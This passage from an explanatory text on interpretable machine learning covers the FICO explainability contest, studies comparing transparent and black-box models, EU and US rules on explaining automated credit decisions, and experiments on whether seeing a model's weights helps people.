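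Accounts of the task differ. According to DQINDIA's *FICO Announces Winners of Inaugural xML Challenge*, FICO wanted models that were both highly accurate and explainable. Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin wrote in 2019 that the goal was to create a complicated black box and explain how it worked. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, describe guidelines that fit both accounts. FICO asked for explanations of the model as a whole and of single predictions, but did not require that people be able to follow the whole model, so a black box with post-hoc explanations would have qualified.

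Chen and colleagues, a team based mainly at Duke University that included Rudin, chose a readable model over a black box. Each of the 23 inputs was already meaningful to people, so the learning program did not have to construct its own features, as a neural network must when it starts from pixels. They argued that most methods perform almost equally well on data like this, so a readable model should be no less accurate.

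They also distrusted explanations that come from outside the model. A lender might tell one applicant that she has too many accounts open, even though the same model approved someone else with the same number. But they conceded that FICO might prefer to keep a secret formula, and they were not sure they had served FICO's needs as well as those of its customers.

### A scorecard in two layers

The Duke model resembles the scorecards that banks have long built by hand. FICO's credit score, for instance, combines five categories, including payment history (35%) and amounts owed (30%). *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of how the contest model works.

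The first layer consists of ten subscales, each of which covers between one and four related inputs. The program cuts each input at several thresholds and learns how many points each threshold is worth. One subscale uses only the "external risk estimate", a combined rating on which higher numbers mean a safer borrower:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Estimate below 64 | +0.782 |
| Estimate below 71 | +0.748 |
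| Estimate below 76 | +0.595 |
| Estimate below 81 | +0.768 |
| Any recorded estimate | −1.094 |

A borrower with an estimate of 33 meets all five conditions and gets 1.799 points. One with 73 meets the last three and gets 0.269, and one with 85 gets −1.094. The program cannot give negative points for falling below a threshold, so a worse rating can never reduce the predicted risk. Chen and colleagues note that lenders need such constraints. Without them, a model might treat a longer credit history as a reason to refuse somebody, which could break fair-lending rules.

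Each subscale $k$ adds up its points, adds a baseline $b_k$ and converts the total into a probability of default, $r_k$. The second layer combines the ten probabilities:

$$r_k=\sigma\Bigl(b_k+\sum_{p\in P_k} f_p(x_p)\Bigr),\qquad r=\sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k r_k\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $P_k$ is the set of inputs in the subscale, $f_p(x_p)$ is the number of points for input $p$, $b$ is the final baseline, and $\alpha_k$ is the subscale's weight, which cannot be negative. The result $r$ is the predicted probability that the borrower will default.

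The team's demonstration case has a predicted risk of 95.2%, which corresponds to a final score of about 2.99 before the conversion. The subscale for late payments added 1.973 points to the score, and the one for length of credit history added 1.947. A loan officer can work out with a pocket calculator that if late payments had added only 1 point, the score would have been about 2.01 and the risk 88%.

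Formally, the model is a small neural network, which supports Lipton's warning against judging transparency by the type of model. It is decomposable because, unlike in an ordinary network, each input feeds into only one subscale and every subscale has its own meaning. It is less clear whether the model is also simulatable, because 23 inputs with several thresholds each make the calculation long. The team built a web page that displays every step.

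They also offered shorter accounts of single predictions, which they call summary-explanations. One such explanation is that the model predicted high risk for all 700 people in the data whose external estimate was at most 63 and whose card balances were at least 73% of their limits. To produce these explanations, a program searches for a short rule that no case in the data contradicts. The rule is true of the borrowers in the data, but it does not describe how the model calculated its predictions, and a new applicant could be an exception.

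The shortest rules are sometimes the weakest because they cover few people. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* cites a study in which the shortest rules had 2.9 conditions on average, but 9.7% of them covered fewer than ten people. Allowing up to two more conditions and choosing the rule that covered the most people reduced that share to 0.2%.

### The scores

Chen and colleagues compared their model with other methods by splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part in turn. They ran most methods twice, once on the original inputs and once on inputs that their program had cut at thresholds. XGBoost, a popular black-box method, adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

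| Method | Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model | Thresholds | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | Thresholds | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | Thresholds | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Neural network with two layers | Thresholds | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | Thresholds | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| XGBoost | Original | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Neural network with two layers | Original | 68.4% | 0.750 |

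The top four results are best read as a tie. The two-layer model leads XGBoost by 0.6 percentage points, but its accuracy across the ten test sets had a standard deviation of 2 points. The team also ran the rival methods itself, which may have favored its own model, since developers usually know best how to get good results from their own method. The evidence that transparency did not reduce accuracy here is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved accuracy.

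How the inputs were prepared mattered more than which of the best methods was used. Splitting the inputs at thresholds raised XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points, almost four times the gap between it and the two-layer model. Plain logistic regression on the same thresholds did as well as the networks. The subscales added little accuracy, and their main benefit is that a person can discuss late payments separately from, say, the length of a credit history.

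### How the judges ranked the entries

First place and 5,000 dollars went to Sanjeeb Dash, Oktay Günlük and Dennis Wei of IBM Research, not to the Duke team. DQINDIA reports that the ranking depended on how useful an explanation was to a data scientist who knew the field but could not see the model's prediction, and on how long it took to go through. Hiding the prediction presumably tested whether the explanation alone conveyed it. Readers do have limited patience, but scoring explanations partly on time favours short ones over complete ones.

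A New York University team took second place with an entry that two undergraduates had worked on in a summer programme, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*. FICO gave the Duke team a separate Recognition Award and $3,000 for its fully transparent model and its web page.

The IBM team's method was also transparent, producing a handful of yes-or-no rules that a person can read in seconds. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* objects that these rules leave out late payments, the age of accounts and other things borrowers would expect to count. It adds that loan officers want a graded risk, not just a yes or no. It reports 71.1% accuracy and an AUC of only 0.621 for the rules.

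That AUC looks too low, because a yes-or-no rule with 71.1% accuracy should have an AUC of about 0.71 when half of the borrowers default. The Duke team may have turned the rules into scores in some other way. Even 0.71 is well below 0.806, because such a rule cannot rank the borrowers within each group. The contest therefore shows a trade-off between two transparent models. The IBM rules are quicker to read, but the Duke scorecard classifies about 27 more borrowers in 1,000 correctly.

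The scores suggest that a lender did not need a complex algorithm for this task. FICO drew much the same conclusion from research on its own US score, writing that "highly predictive models don't need to be black boxes", at least in credit scoring. However, a FICO vice president said the contest winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable".

### Why so many methods tie

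One reason a simple model can do well on credit data is that people have already built many of the features it needs. A column such as "months since the last late payment" summarises years of records in a form that helps predict repayment, and a simple model can use it as it stands. A model for X-rays has to build such features itself, which is where deep networks gain their advantage.

Another reason is noise, which means influences on the outcome that the data do not record. People often miss payments because they fall ill or lose a job, and a credit file doesn't show either in advance. If 70% of borrowers with identical files default, even the best possible model will misclassify 30% of them.

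Noise also makes fine distinctions hard to learn. If two groups of 50 borrowers have true default risks of 55% and 45%, the safer group will have more defaults than the riskier one in about 13% of samples. A flexible model that separates the groups will then learn the difference backwards, while a simple model that treats them as one group will avoid this error. If the true risks were 95% and 5%, such a reversal would practically never happen, and the flexible model could safely use the distinction.

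Such ties are a case of the Rashomon effect, which Breiman named after a 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events, in the very paper that handed out the grades. Researchers call the collection of tied models the Rashomon set. For a family of models $\mathcal{F}$, an error rate $L$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the set is

$$R_\varepsilon=\Bigl\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\;L(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}L(g)+\varepsilon\Bigr\}.$$

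If the two-layer model were the best one available for FICO's data, the set of models within one percentage point of it would also include XGBoost, logistic regression and the two-layer neural network, so it would contain both readable and unreadable models.

Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a model that people can understand. On a map where models that make similar predictions lie close together, simple models would be scattered about, and the Rashomon set would be the patch that contains the accurate models. A large patch is likely to include a simple model, but a tiny one may well include none.

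This argument is about likelihood, and it can fail. On raw images, all the simple models may lie far from the accurate ones. Even if a good simple model exists, it can be hard to find, as CORELS's search for its three rules illustrates. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists ten technical challenges for the field, and the first is how to optimise sparse logical models such as decision trees.

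### Newer comparisons

One contest cannot settle a general question, and researchers have since tested transparent models on many more datasets. The largest of the recent comparisons is Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They evaluated 16 transparent methods on 216 real datasets, in more than 700,000 training runs. (Nine of the methods predict numbers and seven predict yes-or-no outcomes. Four methods do both, so there are twelve different ones.)

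The study included no black boxes, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a transparent model. It does show that the loss will depend on which transparent method a researcher chooses. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines, the additive models that other researchers have used for storms and landslides, ranked first, and linear regression ranked near the bottom. An experiment that used linear regression to represent all transparent models would therefore exaggerate the loss. For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had only a slight lead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

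Transparency also required more computing time. A program that searches for the best small decision tree took roughly 100 times as long as the standard program. Its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) is mainly about how to test explanations, but it also reports AUCs for black boxes and simpler models predicting the outcomes themselves. Across the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, four kinds of black box averaged 0.917, an additive model with one smooth curve per input averaged 0.900, and a linear model averaged 0.883. Given 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes would put about 83 pairs in the wrong order and the additive model 100. The additive model's loss is small on the AUC scale from 0.5 to 1, but it amounts to about 20% more mistakes.

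The figures may understate the gap, since 0.917 is the average of the four black boxes and a developer would use the best one. They may also overstate it. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions between inputs, and this additive model had no terms for pairs of inputs. The 2015 pneumonia model had ten such terms, and a person could still read it.

Selbæk and Hammer's theory also weakens the case for using a black box and explaining it afterwards. A lender might explain a black box with one curve per input, showing how the prediction changes with that input. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the inputs are independent, adding up the right curves gives the best additive approximation of the black box, which leaves out all interactions between inputs. Inputs are rarely independent in practice, but the result was similar. A predictor assembled from SHAP curves reached an AUC of 0.895,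 close to the additive model's 0.900. Someone who reads only such curves learns little more than an additive model would have shown them, and does not see the interactions that make the black box more accurate.

Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, compared a single small tree with XGBoost. The following are five of their datasets, including FICO's:

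| Dataset | Single tree | XGBoost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll on healthy ageing | 80.3% | 80.0% | −0.3 |
| FICO credit data | 70.5% | 71.2% | 0.6 |
| Phishing websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 2.1 |
| California housing | 88.9% | 91.0% | 2.1 |
| Wine | 83.4% | 88.6% | 5.2 |

The difference on FICO's data is within the margin of error, but the difference on the wine data is far too large to be due to chance. Heile and colleagues report that the gap tends to disappear when outcomes are noisy. However, a single tree is a demanding test of transparent models because it is one of the most compact kinds. A readable additive model might close part of the 5.2-point gap.

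### Letting a black box handle the hard cases

A developer who faces such a gap can use a transparent model for some cases and a black box for the rest. In a hybrid model, a decision tree sorts the cases, gives its own answer at some endpoints and passes the cases that reach the other endpoints to a black box. Because the tree determines which cases are passed on, people can follow that step as well as the tree's own answers.

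Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, use a simple rule to choose which endpoints should defer. If $n$ training cases reach an endpoint, the tree defers there when

$$e_{\text{black box}}+\lambda n<e_{\text{tree}},$$

where the two $e$ terms count the errors that each would make and $\lambda$ is the price of losing transparency for one case. Take an endpoint with 100 cases, where the tree's best single answer would be wrong 30 times and the black box 15 times. With $\lambda=0.1$, deferring costs 15 + 10 = 25, which is less than 30, so the tree defers. With $\lambda=0.2$ the cost is 35, and the tree keeps the cases. The developer has to state openly how much accuracy a readable decision is worth.

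The deferral rule works well even when it is applied after an ordinary tree has been built. Schwartz and colleagues compared this approach with more elaborate methods that plan for deferral while building the tree. Averaged over 15 datasets, the methods' overall scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Heile and colleagues use several trees in a row. The first tree passes its difficult cases to a second, which may pass some on again, and only the remaining cases go to XGBoost. On the wine data, sending at most a quarter of the cases to XGBoost raised accuracy from 83.4% to 87.9%, most of the way to XGBoost's 88.6%. The same limit made practically no difference on FICO's data because there was little to gain. To come within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets, the trees had to defer about 40% of cases. The cases they kept needed few questions, averaging no more than 7.5 on any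 dataset even at 50% deferral.

If the cases are loan applications, the forty percent deferred to the black box represent a lot of people. These applicants also have the most reason to ask for an explanation, because the trees defer the difficult cases. Heile and colleagues note that with a single deferring tree, the black box's error rate on the deferred cases can be more than ten times the tree's error rate on the rest. A lender using such a model could give clear reasons for its safest decisions, but for the others it could explain only why the tree had deferred them.

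Hybrids can also extend some transparency to images. Schwartz and colleagues tried one on photographs of 200 bird species. A neural network first checked each photograph for 112 features, such as wing colour, and a tree then either named the species or passed the case to a black box. The hybrid was as accurate as an existing model that used a network of about 60,000 parameters for the second step, and the tree decided 57% of the cases without the black box. However, its explanations start from the features the network detects, so if the network wrongly detects a red wing, the path through the tree will not show why.

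### Always, never or sometimes

Discussions of the trade-off often mix up three claims: that transparency always reduces accuracy, that it never does, and that the effect depends on the data.

One version of the first claim is true by definition. If a family of models $\mathcal{F}$ contains all the transparent models $\mathcal{S}$ and others besides, then

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}L(f)\le\min_{f\in\mathcal{S}}L(f),$$

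because having more options cannot make the best option worse. But the two sides can be equal, and the inequality compares the best models that exist, not the ones that a program finds from 10,000 noisy records. A program with more options also has more opportunities to mistake chance for a pattern. That is how random forests could do worse than a scorecard on FICO's data. As a statement about the models people actually use, the first claim is false, and the credit data, the pneumonia data and the Broward County arrests each provide a counterexample.

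The second claim is false too. The wine data contradict it for small trees, Selbæk and Hammer's results contradict it for simple additive models, and chest X-rays are a harder case than either. Rudin, who has called the trade-off a myth, limits her argument to data with meaningful inputs, and she co-wrote the study with the 5.2-point gap. She also argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset are unfair to transparent models, because analysts who can read a model notice mistakes in the data, correct them and train a better one. The pneumonia graphs did expose such mistakes, but cleaner data would also help a black box, just as the Duke team's thresholds helped XGBoost.

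The evidence supports the third claim, that the loss of accuracy depends on the data, but this is of little use without knowing which data make the loss large. Transparent models tend to lose little accuracy when outcomes are noisy or when people have already made the inputs meaningful. They tend to lose much more when inputs interact strongly or are raw, as pixels are. Language models, whose inputs are text, need separate tests. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which transparent method would do best from measurable properties of a dataset, such as its size and the overlap between the classes. This worked fairly well when the methods were predicting numbers but almost never for yes-or-no outcomes, which include most decisions about loans, bail and treatment.

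A developer therefore has to train both a transparent model and an opaque one and compare them, which takes little computing time for a table of 10,000 rows. The comparison shows how many extra errors the transparent model makes, and people still have to decide whether to accept them. A single decision tree makes about 6 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than the opaque model on FICO's data and 52 more on the wine data. Even 6 per 1,000 may matter to a lender with a million applicants, but if it chooses the opaque model, it has to explain to the people it refuses why it uses a model that they cannot check.

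## A refused phone contract in Vienna and the right to an explanation

A company in the European Union that uses an automated system to reject someone may have to explain the decision to that person, however accurate its model is. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what such an explanation must contain in a case about a phone contract that would have cost ten euros a month.

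### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The customer, called CK in the court papers, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her how it had assessed her. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her any more than it already had.

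The information the agency had given CK did not fit the refusal. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the agency had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The decision became final, but the agency gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, concluded that the agency had already done enough, and CK challenged that conclusion in a Vienna court.

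The Vienna court now had to specify what information the agency owed CK, and it appointed an expert. The expert's list of what the agency should disclose included the data it had used, the formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different people would get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

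### What the agency had to explain

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that affect them significantly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision, if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. A credit agency can therefore have a duty to explain its scoring to a customer it never dealt with.

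The CJEU interpreted the phrase as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. Its main argument was that the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The customer must be able to tell which of her data the agency used, and the agency can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own.

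An invented example shows what a customer needs. An agency gives each applicant a value from 0 to 100 for age, for address and for sex, averages the three and rejects anyone below 65. One applicant gets 90, 20 and 70, so her score is

$$\frac{90+20+70}{3}=60.$$

Telling her that the three facts had equal weight would be true, but she would not learn that her address was the problem. The formula would not help either without the three values. If the agency told her that she would have passed with an address rated 35 or higher, she could check whether it had the right address and object to its use of addresses at all. The CJEU suggested this kind of explanation, writing that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and her colleagues favour.

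In this example the company could show the applicant the sum. The CJEU objected to complex formulas, but its reasoning may allow a lender to meet the duty with a scorecard that a customer can follow. A lender using the Duke team's model could print the applicant's points on each subscale and name the subscales that counted most against her. With a black box, the lender would first have to find out why the model refused her.

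The predictive accuracy of the agency's score played no part in the ruling. When the judges discuss accuracy, they mean whether CK's data, or the agency's account of how it used them, are correct. CK could not have learned from a published accuracy of 99% whether the agency had used her address or whether her own score was wrong. Full technical disclosure might contain the answer, but the customer would have to find it. The GDPR duty is to explain a particular decision to the person it affects. This doesn't require anyone to be able to follow the whole model, and an expert's ability to do so isn't enough to meet the duty.

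### Weighing trade secrets

A company may believe that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data. The CJEU held that it must then hand the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had ruled out access, as a general rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this because a country can't fix in advance the result of a balance that has to be struck case by case. (The Wisconsin judges who ruled on COMPAS never learned its weights.)

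Even short explanations can give away a good deal of a formula. Suppose the score is a weighted sum and an applicant falls $g$ points short. If each unit of input $i$ is worth $w_i$ points, she would have passed by improving that input alone by

$$d_i=\frac{g}{w_i},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{w_i}{w_j}=\frac{d_j}{d_i}.$$

An applicant who learns that she would have passed with 2,000 euros less debt, or with four more years at her address, can work out that each extra year counts as much as 500 euros less debt in the formula. One such statement for every input would reveal the relative weights of all the inputs. A company that wants to keep its formula secret therefore has a reason to tell applicants about as few of these changes as it can.

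### Separate duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats accuracy and transparency as separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

*Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions along with the measures it used. *Article 13*, also on the Commission's site, requires the system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It lists the level of accuracy and information for interpreting the output as separate items that the instructions must contain.

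Excelling at one duty doesn't excuse a provider from the other. A credit model that is right 95% of the time would still breach Article 13 if the bank's staff couldn't interpret its scores, and a perfectly readable model that barely beat guessing would presumably breach Article 15. But neither article sets a minimum accuracy score or a test of readability. In Article 13, the items about explaining and interpreting output apply only "where applicable", while the item on accuracy has no such qualification.

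Article 13 protects the bank rather than the applicant, whose right is in Article 86. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right can apply when a loan officer refuses someone based on an AI system's output, whereas the GDPR right applies only to decisions a computer makes alone. Article 86 may also require less explanation than the GDPR. A bank might say that a low score led to the refusal without explaining what produced the score. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which such an answer would not do.

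Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a case like CK's would stay under the GDPR. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that this may limit the newer right's practical effect.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 13 and 15, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps the Act's general starting date.

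| Duty | Who must meet it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency to deployers (Article 13) | Provider | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Provider | The same two dates |
| Explanation to the affected person (Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

People have formally had the Article 86 right since August 2026, but it may not yet help them much. The amended Act exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless the design changes significantly after that. "Operators" includes deployers, and the exemption is not limited to the postponed sections. Read literally, the exemption means that a bank with a scoring system from 2026 does not have to give an explanation under Article 86 unless the system's design changes significantly after the postponed rules begin.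 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Courts may read the exemption more narrowly, and the GDPR right does not depend on it.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B expressly bars the lender from giving her failure to reach a qualifying score as the reason.

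The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. An applicant can learn more from the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested, because it tells her how much her data would have had to change for a different decision.

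The commentary accepts more than one way of picking the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These can give different answers, as in this invented case:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
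|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60 | 65 | 72 |
| Debt | 50 | 70 | 74 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 45 | 75 |

Compared with people who just passed, she lost the most points on debt (20), but compared with everyone, she lost the most on the length of her credit history (35). The scoring system is as transparent as a model can be and both reasons are true, but she would probably respond to each differently.

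The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied the rule to machine learning in a 2022 circular. It stated that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. A circular is only guidance, and the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on guidance, because Congress wrote it into the Act.

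### Explanations that sound right

A company can answer a request made under these rights with a plausible but false explanation, and the customer would find it hard to notice. CK had reason to be suspicious only because her good score clashed with the refusal. If the agency had sent her a poor score and the same remark about equal weighting, she would have seen nothing wrong.

The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" rules out an invented rationale. The judges held that the agency must explain how it reached the result that led to the refusal, but they did not adopt the expert's proposal to give CK other people's scores for comparison. Checking the explanation is therefore mostly a job for courts and data protection authorities, and the GDPR lets the authorities obtain the information they need. Some explanations are easy to check. If an agency tells a customer that she would have passed with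 2,000 euros less debt, an official can enter the lower figure and run the model again.

Claims about how much each input mattered are harder to check. Some calculations, as in the earlier SHAP example, give a postcode a share of the risk even though the model never used it. The CJEU did not say how close an approximation has to be to count as the procedure actually applied. A company can also mislead with true statements. If several changes would have reversed the decision, it can tell the customer only about the least embarrassing one. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and this requirement should limit such selective explanations if someone enforces it.

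### Would people game the criteria?

Companies also object that applicants will exploit any criteria they learn about. The harm depends on whether the change that raises an applicant's score also lowers the risk. An applicant who pays off a debt is a safer customer, so the lender benefits from her knowing what to do. "Strategic Classification", by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, gives an example where the score would improve without the outcome improving. The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a student will do, but if colleges admitted students on that basis, parents would buy books and leave them unread.

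Gaming of this kind makes a model less accurate. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants have a landline, and 5% of them default, compared with 15% of the other 500. The word gets out that landlines help, and 250 of the others install one without becoming any more reliable. The default rate among people with a landline rises to

$$\frac{500\times 0.05+250\times 0.15}{750}\approx 8.3\%.$$

Having a landline still predicts something, but much less than before. A test on held-out records would not have revealed the problem, because the people in those records had no reason to install landlines. Transparency does reduce accuracy here, and comparing a readable model with a black box on old data does not measure this loss.

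The objection is weak for the facts the expert mentioned in CK's case. Nobody can change her date of birth, and few people would move house for a ten-euro phone contract. FICO publishes how much each category counts towards its credit score, and lenders still use the score. If a criterion is easy to fake, a lender can drop or verify it. The lender should probably do that anyway, since some applicants will find out about the criterion without an official explanation.

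### Enforcement since the ruling

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, according to its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Its interpretation binds other national courts that face the same issue. The Vienna court still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell CK, more than five years after she had won a final decision. Few people would fight that long over a phone contract, so the right to an explanation depends heavily on regulators who act without waiting for a lawsuit.

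Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company about 492,000 euros in the autumn of 2025. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications from several customers despite their good credit, and had not adequately explained the decisions when they asked for reasons.

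## Whether seeing the model helps people: an experiment with apartment prices

An explanation is supposed to help a refused customer spot a bad decision. A doctor or judge who uses a model has a similar need, to know when to follow its predictions and when to overrule them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's workings helps with this, in four experiments with 3,800 people. They published their hypotheses before collecting the data. Seeing the workings of a small model helped people predict what it would do, but it did not improve their own estimates. In three of the four experiments, it made them worse at correcting the model's largest mistakes.

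### Four displays of the same predictions

The team recruited members of the public online and asked them to estimate the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bathrooms, the floor area and the distance from the subway.

In the first experiment, the team randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had the help of a linear model, which used either two of the facts or all eight. It appeared either with its weights visible or as a black box, with arrows leading from the facts into a box labelled "model". The fifth group had no model. The small model was

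$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000.$$

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet therefore came out at $1,015,000, which the screen rounded to $1.0 million.

A readable model and a black box usually make different predictions, so people may do better with one because its predictions are better, whether or not they understand it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ruled this out by giving both models the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, and by choosing ordinary apartments for which their rounded predictions agreed. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from the display. The black box was the same linear model with its weights hidden, but participants could not know that.

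Each person practised on ten apartments and learned the true price after each estimate. Twelve new apartments followed, without feedback. For each one, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The team measured three things:

- how far the guess was from the model's prediction, which tests whether people can simulate the model
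- how far people's own estimates were from the model's prediction on ten ordinary apartments, where following it would have paid off
- the same distance on two unusual apartments, where the model's price was much too high.

### Ordinary apartments

The averages for the ten ordinary apartments, from the version that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, were as follows:

| Display | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error of own estimate |
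|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People predicted the output of the small visible model far more accurately than that of the others. Seeing the weights helped only when there were few of them. People who saw eight weights predicted the model's output less accurately than people who saw none.

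Having a model of any kind reduced people's errors by at least a quarter. They would have done better still by copying the predicted prices, which were off by about $165,000 on average, half the error of people working alone. The team had expected people to follow the small model with visible weights more closely than the large black box, but found no significant difference. People did say they were slightly more confident in the small visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

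### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. One of the two unusual apartments was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, and the small model priced it at $1.19 million. The team invented the other, which squeezed one bedroom and three bathrooms into 726 square feet:

$$3\times 350{,}000+726{,}000-260{,}000=1{,}516{,}000.$$

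This apartment has no true price, but it is reasonable to assume, as the team did, that $1.5 million is too much.

The researchers suspected that people who could see the weights would be better at catching the mistake, but they were worse. Their estimates for the invented apartment averaged about $1.43 million, compared with about $1.31 million for people with a black box. Those with the small visible model came closest to the model's inflated price, at $1.48 million. The results for the real apartment are less clear. All four groups stayed about equally far from the model's prediction, but people who had seen the weights were further from the true price. People without any model estimated it most accurately.

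### Three more experiments

New York prices are so high that participants may not have known what was reasonable, so the team repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten to match typical US homes. The results were much the same. The model now priced the invented apartment at $150,000, and people with the small visible model gave an average of $146,000.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of events. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This let the team calculate the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the model:

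$$w=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5.

By this measure too, people followed the small visible model about as closely as the large black box. When both visible models are compared with both black boxes, the statistical tests that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report imply that visible weights made people follow the model slightly less in the first experiment and slightly more in the third, so there is no consistent effect. The harm on unusual apartments disappeared in the third experiment, where people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes about as well as people who didn't.

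The fourth experiment tested a warning. The team gave 800 people the small model, with or without visible weights, and dropped the step in which they guessed its prediction. For unusual apartments, half of the participants saw a message in red pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. The second apartment below, also invented, was even stranger than the first:

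| Apartment | Model's price | Visible, no warning | Black box, no warning | Visible, warning | Black box, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1.5m | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1.1m | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without a warning, people who saw the model's weights gave estimates $110,000 higher for both apartments than people with a black box. With a warning, the gap was zero for the first apartment and $50,000 for the second, and the $50,000 gap was not statistically significant. The warning also improved the estimates of people with a black box, and it had a larger effect than hiding the weights.

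### Too much to look at?

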